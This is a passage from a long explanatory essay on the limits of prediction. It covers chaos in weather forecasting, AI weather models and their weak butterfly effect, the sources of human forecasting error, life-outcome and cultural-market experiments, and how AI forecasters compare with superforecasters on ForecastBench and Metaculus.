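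In principle, she could still get past the barrier. Below about a millimetre, the air's internal friction smooths out the eddies and the first formula applies again, so each tenfold cut in the starting error adds the same amount of time to the forecast. But errors at that scale grow so fast that she would need enormous precision. For ordinary wind speeds, the formula given by Valadão and colleagues implies that to gain even one turnover time of the largest turbulent eddies, she would have to shrink the starting error by a factor with nearly 14,000 digits.

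The random motion of molecules would make her forecasts fail long before that. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) simulated turbulence in which molecular motion was the only source of uncertainty. It made the largest eddies unpredictable within a few turnover times, and weaker noise did not delay this. For air near the ground, their results imply about ten seconds for eddies a metre wide and 17 minutes for eddies a kilometre wide. The range of possible outcomes was the same whichever type of noise they used. A forecaster could therefore still give accurate probabilities for what the eddies would do, even though she could not predict which outcome would occur.

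### How secure the barrier is

No computer could simulate real turbulence at the necessary scale, so Bandak and colleagues used a greatly simplified model that represents all the eddies of a given size by a single number. They present their result as a conjecture about real fluids. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid motion have the property Lorenz described.

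The barrier also depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Slides by ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, show that the sum is finite only if the energy falls off slowly enough towards small sizes. If it falls with the cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance), each halving of size adds as much time as the one before, so the sum has no limit. In the theory of turbulence behind the 0.63, the energy falls with the 5/3 power, so the sum is finite. But *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pattern in the atmosphere changes at a scale of about 400 km, so a single ratio cannot describe every step from eddies to storms.

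Another dispute is over whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, the question in Lorenz's 1972 talk that gave the "butterfly effect" its name. In a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, the atmospheric scientists Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that they could not, because friction between molecules would wipe out so small a disturbance. Valadão and colleagues tested a similar case in a simplified model. The disturbance first shrank, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grew again, but it could shrink so far that it could not be distinguished from the random motion of molecules. The objection may well be right about the butterfly, but it doesn't make the tornado any more predictable, since the random motion of molecules would still disturb the air.

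In practice, today's forecasts may fail for other reasons before they reach Lorenz's barrier. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the broadest features. They suggest that such errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies, often limit regional forecasts. If so, better measurements of the broad features could still improve forecasts considerably.

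*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar figure of two weeks not to Lorenz's argument but to a 1966 report in which errors in an early weather model doubled every five days. Later estimates are similar or somewhat longer. One from 2019 is that forecasts outside the tropics would be skilful about 15 days ahead if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's. Simulations that compare two nearly identical starting states suggest about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

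These limits apply to the weather on particular days, but broad averages can be predictable for much longer. ECMWF reports that its 2013 system could predict the main monthly pattern of tropical rain and wind about 27 days ahead. The system could also predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, several months ahead.

### Can AI see past two weeks?

Weather is a good test of whether AI can move a natural limit, because AI models now forecast it very well and decades of data are available to check them against. For the most striking result, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather made after the outcome is known.

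For each starting time in 2020, the researchers ran GraphCast forward from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. They repeated this hundreds of times, first fitting only two days of weather and then gradually more. The final changes were about as large as the typical errors in the standard estimates.

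Vonich and Hakim fitted 732 hindcasts to 14 days of weather, which cut the average squared error ten days ahead by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. They also fitted 61 hindcasts to 32 days, and these were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts were at five. They remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33.

This is not forecasting, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting conditions. The 33 days are also only one day longer than the 32 days of weather used in the fitting. A real forecaster who had those 32 days of data would start a new forecast on the last of them.

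Part of the correction was the same on every date, and a forecaster could apply that part without knowing the future. Vonich and Hakim tested that part alone, and it reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from corrections specific to each date, which they found by looking at what happened next. They say they have no way to find such corrections in real time.

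Even if the right starting conditions exist, measuring them may be impossible. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days in most cases because ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, couldn't represent the finer adjustments that longer periods needed. For the 32-day cases they used about sixteen digits. No weather station measures temperature or wind to even seven digits. Chaos also makes it easier to fit starting conditions to later weather, since a tiny change at the start can steer the model's weather weeks later.

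Some of the corrections may compensate for GraphCast's faults rather than for errors in the starting conditions. To check this, Vonich and Hakim put the corrected conditions into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the corrected information, so the comparison probably understates how much of the improvement was real. Still, the smaller gain suggests that much of the correction was specific to GraphCast.

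Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors really destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for 30 days. This is a more limited claim than that AI can forecast a month ahead. But they adjusted millions of numbers and already knew the outcome, so they may have found a model run that just happens to stay close to the real weather. Their result would be strong evidence if the starting conditions had come from measurements alone. In a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues accept that optimised starting conditions can extend predictability within AI models, but say that the underlying technique does not remove the limits set by chaos.

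### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit, because small errors do not grow in them as they do in physics-based models. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the differences between pairs of starting states a thousand times smaller than usual. These differences grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in Pangu-Weather. Someone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate the limit would therefore conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts much further than physics-based models suggest.

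*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast features of the weather. To test this, the team trained twelve networks of the same design on data of varying completeness from a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but lacked the butterfly effect. The network trained on the complete data showed something like the effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

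The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time behaved more like a physics-based model when the differences in starting conditions were tiny, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may occur simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one.

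In another test, an AI model trained to reconstruct past weather could do so for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, even though running the physical equations backwards makes errors grow uncontrollably almost immediately. This is further evidence that such models learn a smoother and more predictable system than the real atmosphere.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence for this weakness is thin because the test covered only one starting date, and in three of the models the small-scale errors began near their maximum and had little room to grow. In the fourth, the errors began much smaller but still did not grow as expected.

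Vonich and Hakim reply that AI models may be right to leave this effect out, because small errors may have only a weak influence on large weather patterns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues partly agree. They consider the missing detail an advantage for predicting large patterns several days ahead but a defect for studying how errors grow, and they warn against assuming that physics-based models are right whenever they disagree with AI models. The strongest evidence for a longer limit would be skilful forecasts of the weather on particular days, made in real time three or four weeks ahead.

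### What AI has gained in live use

AI has already improved forecasts for periods well short of the two-week limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that AI models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, and leading forecasting centres now use them. Chen and colleagues cite comparisons in which AI models did better at forecasts of up to ten days, and add that a trained model can run tens of thousands of times faster than a physics-based one.

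Most of these models start from the same kind of estimate of the current atmosphere as physics-based models do, so their advantage comes mainly from making better use of existing information. But Beucler and colleagues note that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes unlike anything in their training data. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, two AI models predicted the storm's path fairly well for the first few days but predicted its strength poorly. A further statistical correction recovered much of the lost accuracy.

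Forecasts can still improve before they reach the supposed barrier. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for about nine days, and the 2019 estimate is that about 15 days would be possible if starting errors were ten times smaller. The two figures come from different tests, so the six-day gap is only rough. Closing it would require better measurements as well as better models.

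## In human affairs, is the limit the forecaster or the world?

Meteorologists can run a weather model thousands of times and watch small errors grow. Nobody has a comparable model of elections or wars, so researchers have to estimate less directly how much of the error in forecasting human affairs is avoidable. They can study what makes some forecasters better than others, which shows how much error better judgment can remove. They can also give many skilled people excellent data and see how much those people still fail to predict.

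### Bias, noise and missing information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares better and worse forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. It traces error to bias, noise and a lack of information, and illustrates the difference with an example in which forecasters state the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score.

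| Forecaster | Stated chance of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Also learns the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Biased: wrongly thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The noisy forecaster's answers vary as much as those of the forecaster who learns the first toss, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome. Her answers average 25%, so she has no bias either.

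For real events, the model treats all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that will appear only later, as adding up to a single number. The event happens if the number is above zero. Across events, the number follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Each forecaster has her own reading of the evidence, Z, which differs from the true sum in three ways:

bias = average of Z − average of the true sum

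information = covariance of Z with the true sum

noise = variance of Z − information

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that will matter. The forecaster doesn't know about her own bias or noise, so she states the probability that would be right if she had neither.

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before each answer was known, on questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They counted "yes" as a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means that forecasters expected too much change.

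| | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The next table shows how much each change reduced the Brier score that the model expects, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| | Total reduction | From less noise | From less bias | From more information |
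|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 7% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training people in teams | 12% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 14% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 18% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 33% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over trained teams came from less noise, and only a fifth from better information. The training was a tutorial meant to correct biases such as ignoring base rates, yet it helped almost entirely by reducing noise. That result partly reflects the model's definition of noise, which includes overconfidence. The project assigned people to training and teams at random but chose superforecasters for their accuracy, so people with very noisy forecasts were unlikely to qualify.

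Satopää and colleagues also estimate what perfect accuracy would require. For untrained individuals, removing noise would account for 55% of the improvement, removing bias for 25% and gaining information for 20%. These figures make the world look more predictable than it is. How much each change contributes depends on which comes first, since perfect information does little for someone whose forecasts are still very noisy, so the method averages over every possible order.

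A better way to estimate how much error comes from people's failings is to remove bias and noise first and leave each forecaster's information unchanged. In the model, using the published estimates, this lowers the expected score of untrained individuals from about 0.25 to 0.13, and that of superforecasters from 0.13 to 0.10. Missing information would therefore account for just over half of the untrained individuals' error and about three quarters of the superforecasters'. Some of that information was available at the time and some depended on events that had not happened yet, but the model cannot separate the two. These shares are rough because the model's expected scores are noticeably worse than those either group actually earned.

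The study covers only the last 60 days before the answer, when teams gained more from reduced bias at longer distances and more from better information as the answer approached. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information. In Tetlock's 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest distance, which suggests that noise is still a large problem there.

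### Adding up risk without practice

People also misjudge how risk accumulates, which hardly matters over 30 days but makes long-range forecasts less accurate. A 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. If a forecaster gives 10% for five years but only 20% for 25, her expected Brier score on the 25-year forecast is 0.044 higher than the 0.242 she would get by compounding correctly.

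Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people often judge how dangerous a government or conflict is and then turn that impression into a probability. Since the impression stays the same however long the period, the probability changes too little. In their study, forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed by an average of eight percentage points from the result of compounding the five-year forecast. Adding up the five-year risks matched the forecasts less well, with an average gap of ten points.

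Not all of the eight points are a mistake. Forecasters had to round small risks down to zero. A 4% risk every five years compounds to 18% over 25 years, but once rounded to zero it stays at zero. Uncertainty about the rate is another good reason to raise later forecasts more slowly, as in the earlier example of a century's risk of war.

Practice might correct such errors, but nobody gets enough of it. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Someone who makes her first 25-year forecasts at 30 sees the results at 55, and if she changes her method then, she will be 80 before she knows whether the change helped. She would need roughly 150 independent forecasts to tell whether the events she calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time rather than 15%, and forecasts about the same 25 years are far from independent.

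Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research in which training improved accuracy by 8 to 12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25 to 40%. Both results come from short-range forecasts, and nobody knows how much of either gain would carry over to forecasts 25 years ahead.

### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well many skilled people could predict life outcomes from the same rich data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results of 160 teams in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship (such as going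 hungry or facing eviction).

Each team received 12,942 pieces of information per family and the true outcomes for 2,121 families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They used R², which measures how much smaller the squared error is, as a share, than if the team had always predicted the average. This is the same sense of skill used for forecasts.

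According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best R² was about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be if the forecast for every child were the average. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

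Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique, so teams with very different methods went wrong on the same families. Choosing a better algorithm from those available would therefore have helped little. The differences that made these families hard to predict were either missing from the data or too complicated to learn from 2,121 examples.

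Lundberg and colleagues' interviews with 40 of the families help to explain why. They found events that happened after the last survey, such as the death of Bella's father, and help that the survey did not record, such as that from Lola's neighbour. They also found that the survey had recorded some information too crudely. At nine, a girl they call Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer covered both mild distance and Hennessey's situation, in which her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

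Timing mattered as well. A boy they call Charles attended an online school. In the one term that counted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered. A prediction of his grades over several years might have been quite accurate.

The interviews did not identify a short list of questions that would have made the predictions much better. Adding many more questions could make the predictions worse unless the number of families also grew, because an algorithm needs more examples to learn how each answer relates to the outcome. Even with 1,000 facts per child, a model that allows any two of them to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate.

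These explanations rely on hindsight, and people can find a plausible story for almost any surprising result. Other children lose a father or play games in the basement without their grades collapsing. The interviews show what kinds of things the data missed, but not how much each kind contributed to the error.

### Richer records and newer models

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which may have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

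The most predictable outcomes were ones that change slowly. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, complicated models improved R² by a median of only 0.06 over a model with a single variable.

Scores that averaged the answers to several questions were easier to predict than single facts, because random variation in the separate answers partly cancels out. Their median R² was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

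All the families in this test belonged to one generation, which made the task easier than real forecasting, where the patterns may have changed by the time the predictions matter. But Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test newer AI models built for such data. Their results so far come from half the families, because they are keeping the other half for a final check.

A Dutch competition used more data and newer methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some models used a survey, and others used government records covering the whole population. The table gives the best result for each data source. F1 combines the two percentages above it (twice their product divided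 by their sum), and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child whom the model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simple model using age, education and family situation | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

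The survey's advantage looks larger than it is, because births were more common among the people in it, which raises F1. When Sivak and colleagues matched the birth rates, its F1 fell to 0.63. But the survey model also had smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people, so the right questions, put to about a thousand people, were more useful than four million records. The most useful question was whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only the answers to this question scored 0.64.

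Two advanced approaches, a language model and a network trained on life histories, scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below the 0.59 of an established method based on decision trees. Adding training data beyond about 100,000 people hardly helped. The five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

The ceiling estimates how far chance limits prediction. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined everything except how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails, which were left to chance. They then tested how well a model given age, partnership and intentions could predict the births. The range reflects uncertainty about how many unplanned births result from failed contraception.

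For the survey, between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap between the best model and perfection lies above this ceiling. This estimate is rough because F1 does not divide neatly into parts and the test covered only 395 people. The real ceiling must be lower, by an unknown amount, because the simulation leaves out other accidents, such as couples meeting or separating.

### Songs in parallel worlds

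None of these studies can prove that an outcome was unpredictable, because someone with better data might have predicted it. For example, when Cantrell and colleagues predicted height from the child's sex alone, their model had an R² of 0.33. A researcher with no other data might have attributed the remaining variation to chance, but adding the child's height at nine raised the R² to 0.62.

Chance is directly visible only when the same situation plays out more than once. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts arranged this in Music Lab, an online market of unknown songs by unknown bands. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* reports that one group of participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so each person chose independently, while the other group could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. *A Cultural Evolution Approach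 to Digital Media* adds that the second group was split at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, but different songs became hits in each. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. Success was also more unequal and less predictable when people could see what others had chosen.

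Repeated worlds let us calculate a limit on forecast accuracy, which is impossible with ordinary data. Suppose a song gets 2% of downloads in three worlds and 10% in a fourth. The best single forecast for all four is the average, 4%, and its typical error is about 3.5 percentage points. A forecaster who knows only what the worlds had in common at the start cannot do better, however well she understands music.

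Pólya's urn shows how early accidents can have such lasting effects. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The best forecast is 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red, the best forecast of the final share is 60%, with a typical error of about five percentage points. Most of the unpredictability comes from the first few draws, so a forecaster who arrives after them can forecast much further ahead.

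Real markets are less extreme than the urn because quality also affects the outcome. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the choices of Music Lab's 14,000 users. Seeing what others had downloaded affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A bad song could therefore attract listeners by luck without persuading them to download it.

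Some accidents also correct themselves. In another experiment described in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, researchers gave new comments on a website an undeserved vote up or down, using more than 100,000 comments in all. An extra vote up led to more votes up. An extra vote down also led to more votes down, but other users voted those comments back up often enough to cancel the effect. A forecaster who knows whether an accident will be corrected in this way knows whether it will matter later.

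Music Lab shows that chance can decide outcomes in a small market where strangers choose free songs, but it doesn't measure how much chance affects politics. Governments and parties have strong reasons to undo accidents that harm them, which could make history more predictable than the song market. They can also exploit accidents that help them, which could make it less predictable.

### How far a post will spread

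Social media is a larger setting than Music Lab, with far more data on each item. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using detailed information about the posts, the people who wrote them and how widely those people's earlier posts had spread. Their best models still explained less than half of the variation.

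Martin and colleagues then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could set every detail and run the process repeatedly. Better predictions were possible in principle, but only with almost perfect knowledge of how appealing each post was. Even small errors in that knowledge considerably lowered the best achievable accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit was probably not far above what their models had already achieved.

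The conclusion depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. The study's models may have missed clues to a real post's appeal, and AI models that can read the posts might pick up some of them. The result is best read as an estimate of the limit on accuracy for forecasts made before a post starts to spread. Once it does, early results should make its final size much easier to predict, as with the urn.

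Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media*, found that the most extreme successes were the most predictable. They measured how well one can identify in advance the items most likely to succeed, which is compatible with being unable to predict how successful each one will be. For example, a video from a famous channel may be a hundred times more likely than an average one to get 10 million views, even if nobody can say whether it will get 2 million or 20 million.

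### What a single run of history can show

We cannot rerun world politics to see how often each outcome would occur. Satopää and colleagues give the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 American election at about 70%. She lost, but a single result cannot show that such a forecast was wrong.

The result is still weak evidence. Silver gave the actual outcome a 30% chance and a rival forecaster gave it 10%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Silver by three to one. Over many elections such evidence adds up and can show who is better calibrated and who has more skill.

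Even a very long forecasting record cannot show how much better anyone could have done. Imagine 100 elections in which a forecaster always gives the favourite a 70% chance, and 70 favourites win. Each election may have been a 70–30 gamble, or 70 may have been certain wins for the favourite and 30 certain losses, which a better-informed forecaster could have told apart. The record would be the same either way. Only rerunning the elections would tell us which is true, because the same candidates would win every time only in the second case.

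Simulated societies would allow such reruns. A researcher could stop a simulation at a certain year, run it forward 1,000 times with small random differences, and count how often a coup follows. If a coup follows in 300 runs, its true chance is about 30%. A forecaster who said 50% would have an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.04 came from her error and 0.21 was unavoidable. Tetlock and colleagues favour simulations for this reason and because they could give forecasters quick feedback on long-range forecasts, which is impossible with real history.

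Satopää and colleagues tried a small version of this by asking people to predict how computer programs would play a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or betray the other. Some people saw twice as many earlier rounds, some saw records with random errors, and some saw records with errors that all went the same way. The model correctly classified these as differences in information, noise and bias. Researchers have since used simulated games to test AI forecasters.

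A simulation can measure only the randomness its designers build into it. The simulated world will be too predictable if they leave out the personal quarrels and accidents that sometimes start wars, and too unpredictable if they make people's choices too random. Researchers could check a simulation by testing whether real events occur as often as it implies, but for 25-year forecasts this would again take decades.

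### How the balance changes with distance

The earlier example of two parties, with a 10% chance each year that power changes hands, shows how each source of error can change with distance into the future. One forecaster does not know who governs today and always says 50%. Another knows but always gives the governing party a 90% chance, which is right for next year and too high for any later year. The table shows how much each mistake adds to the expected Brier score, and how much error remains for a forecaster who makes neither.

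| Forecast horizon | Cost of not knowing who governs | Cost of always saying 90% | Error that nobody can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.160 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 5 years | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.223 |
| 10 years | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| 25 years | under 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.250 |

Missing information adds less error as forecasts reach further ahead, because it can't add more than full knowledge of the present would remove. Unavoidable error grows until it equals the error of forecasting the base rate. Error from poor judgment doesn't have to shrink, and here it accounts for nearly two fifths of the second forecaster's error at 25 years. But correcting her overconfidence would only lower her score from 0.41 to 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast, so she still couldn't say which party will govern.

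Elections, prices and most other things that fluctuate probably follow this pattern. Over a few months, better judgment and more information can both improve forecasts a great deal, as the superforecasters' results show. Over decades, better judgment should mostly improve calibration and add little resolution. The exceptions are slow-moving variables and processes whose early chance events have already happened, where present conditions are still a good guide to the distant future. Nuclear proliferation seems to have been one, since specialists still forecast it clearly better than other educated people did 25 years ahead.

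The direction of this shift is fairly certain, because it follows from the way information fades, but its speed in human affairs is uncertain. The evidence on bias and noise covers two months, the Dutch competition three years and the Fragile Families data six. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall with distance but say researchers have not yet measured how fast. For political forecasts 10 or 25 years ahead, nobody has measured how much of the error is unavoidable, and one run of history may never provide enough data to do so.

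## Do AI forecasters see further ahead than people?

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is little evidence about longer periods, and some of it suggests that the best models over short periods can do worse than weaker models over long ones.

An AI forecaster usually combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with software that guides it through a research routine. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning and produces a probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) says he thinks AI's main advantage is diligence. He works with Preseen, another company that builds AI forecasters. To answer one question, Preseen's system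 read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

Such research mainly supplies missing information. If that information matters less in longer-range forecasts, as in the earlier example of two parties that alternate in power, AI's diligence should help it most in forecasting the near future.

### ForecastBench

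The claim that AI has caught up with people rests largely on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As the research group Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot be in the models' training data because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Forecast horizons run from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

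In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because the test could easily miss a modest difference. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

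Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are known to improve accuracy. The company also argues that many of the questions suit machines. Dataset questions reward looking up long records and calculating base rates, and some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, reward much the same work.

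The institute had already conceded part of this in its announcement. It warned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from forecasts collected in 2024, which becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It emphasized Cassi's result on market questions because it considers them the better test of judgment. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set one model against the median of a crowd. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

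The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### What copying the market price is worth

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a forecaster can do fairly well by repeating it. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well such copying scores. The scores below use ForecastBench's scale, which subtracts the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 50.

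| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster that copied the market price. The basic models got most of their apparent skill from that price, and would have scored better if they had submitted it unchanged.

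Cassi's system and the superforecasters both improved on the market price they were shown, so copying it does not explain the result at the top. They also beat the newer price from the day forecasts were due, which ForecastBench did not show them. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 lower than that price's, and Cassi's was 0.022 lower. Both leads are uncertain. The superforecasters' lead is based on 57 resolved questions and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035. When Dominus adjusted for the chance that some of the 527 entries looked good by luck, none reliably beat the market. Seeing the same price helped both sides and probably made them look more alike.

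Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the Federal Reserve makes only about eight a year, so the sample is small.

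### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions at the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

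| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

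The contest tests only short-range forecasts. In the spring season, Metaculus compared the bot and professional teams on 99 questions that all resolved between January and May 2026. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. He based this partly on the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's bot came third. By late August, according to de Neufville, bots held five of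 the top ten places in the summer cup, including first.

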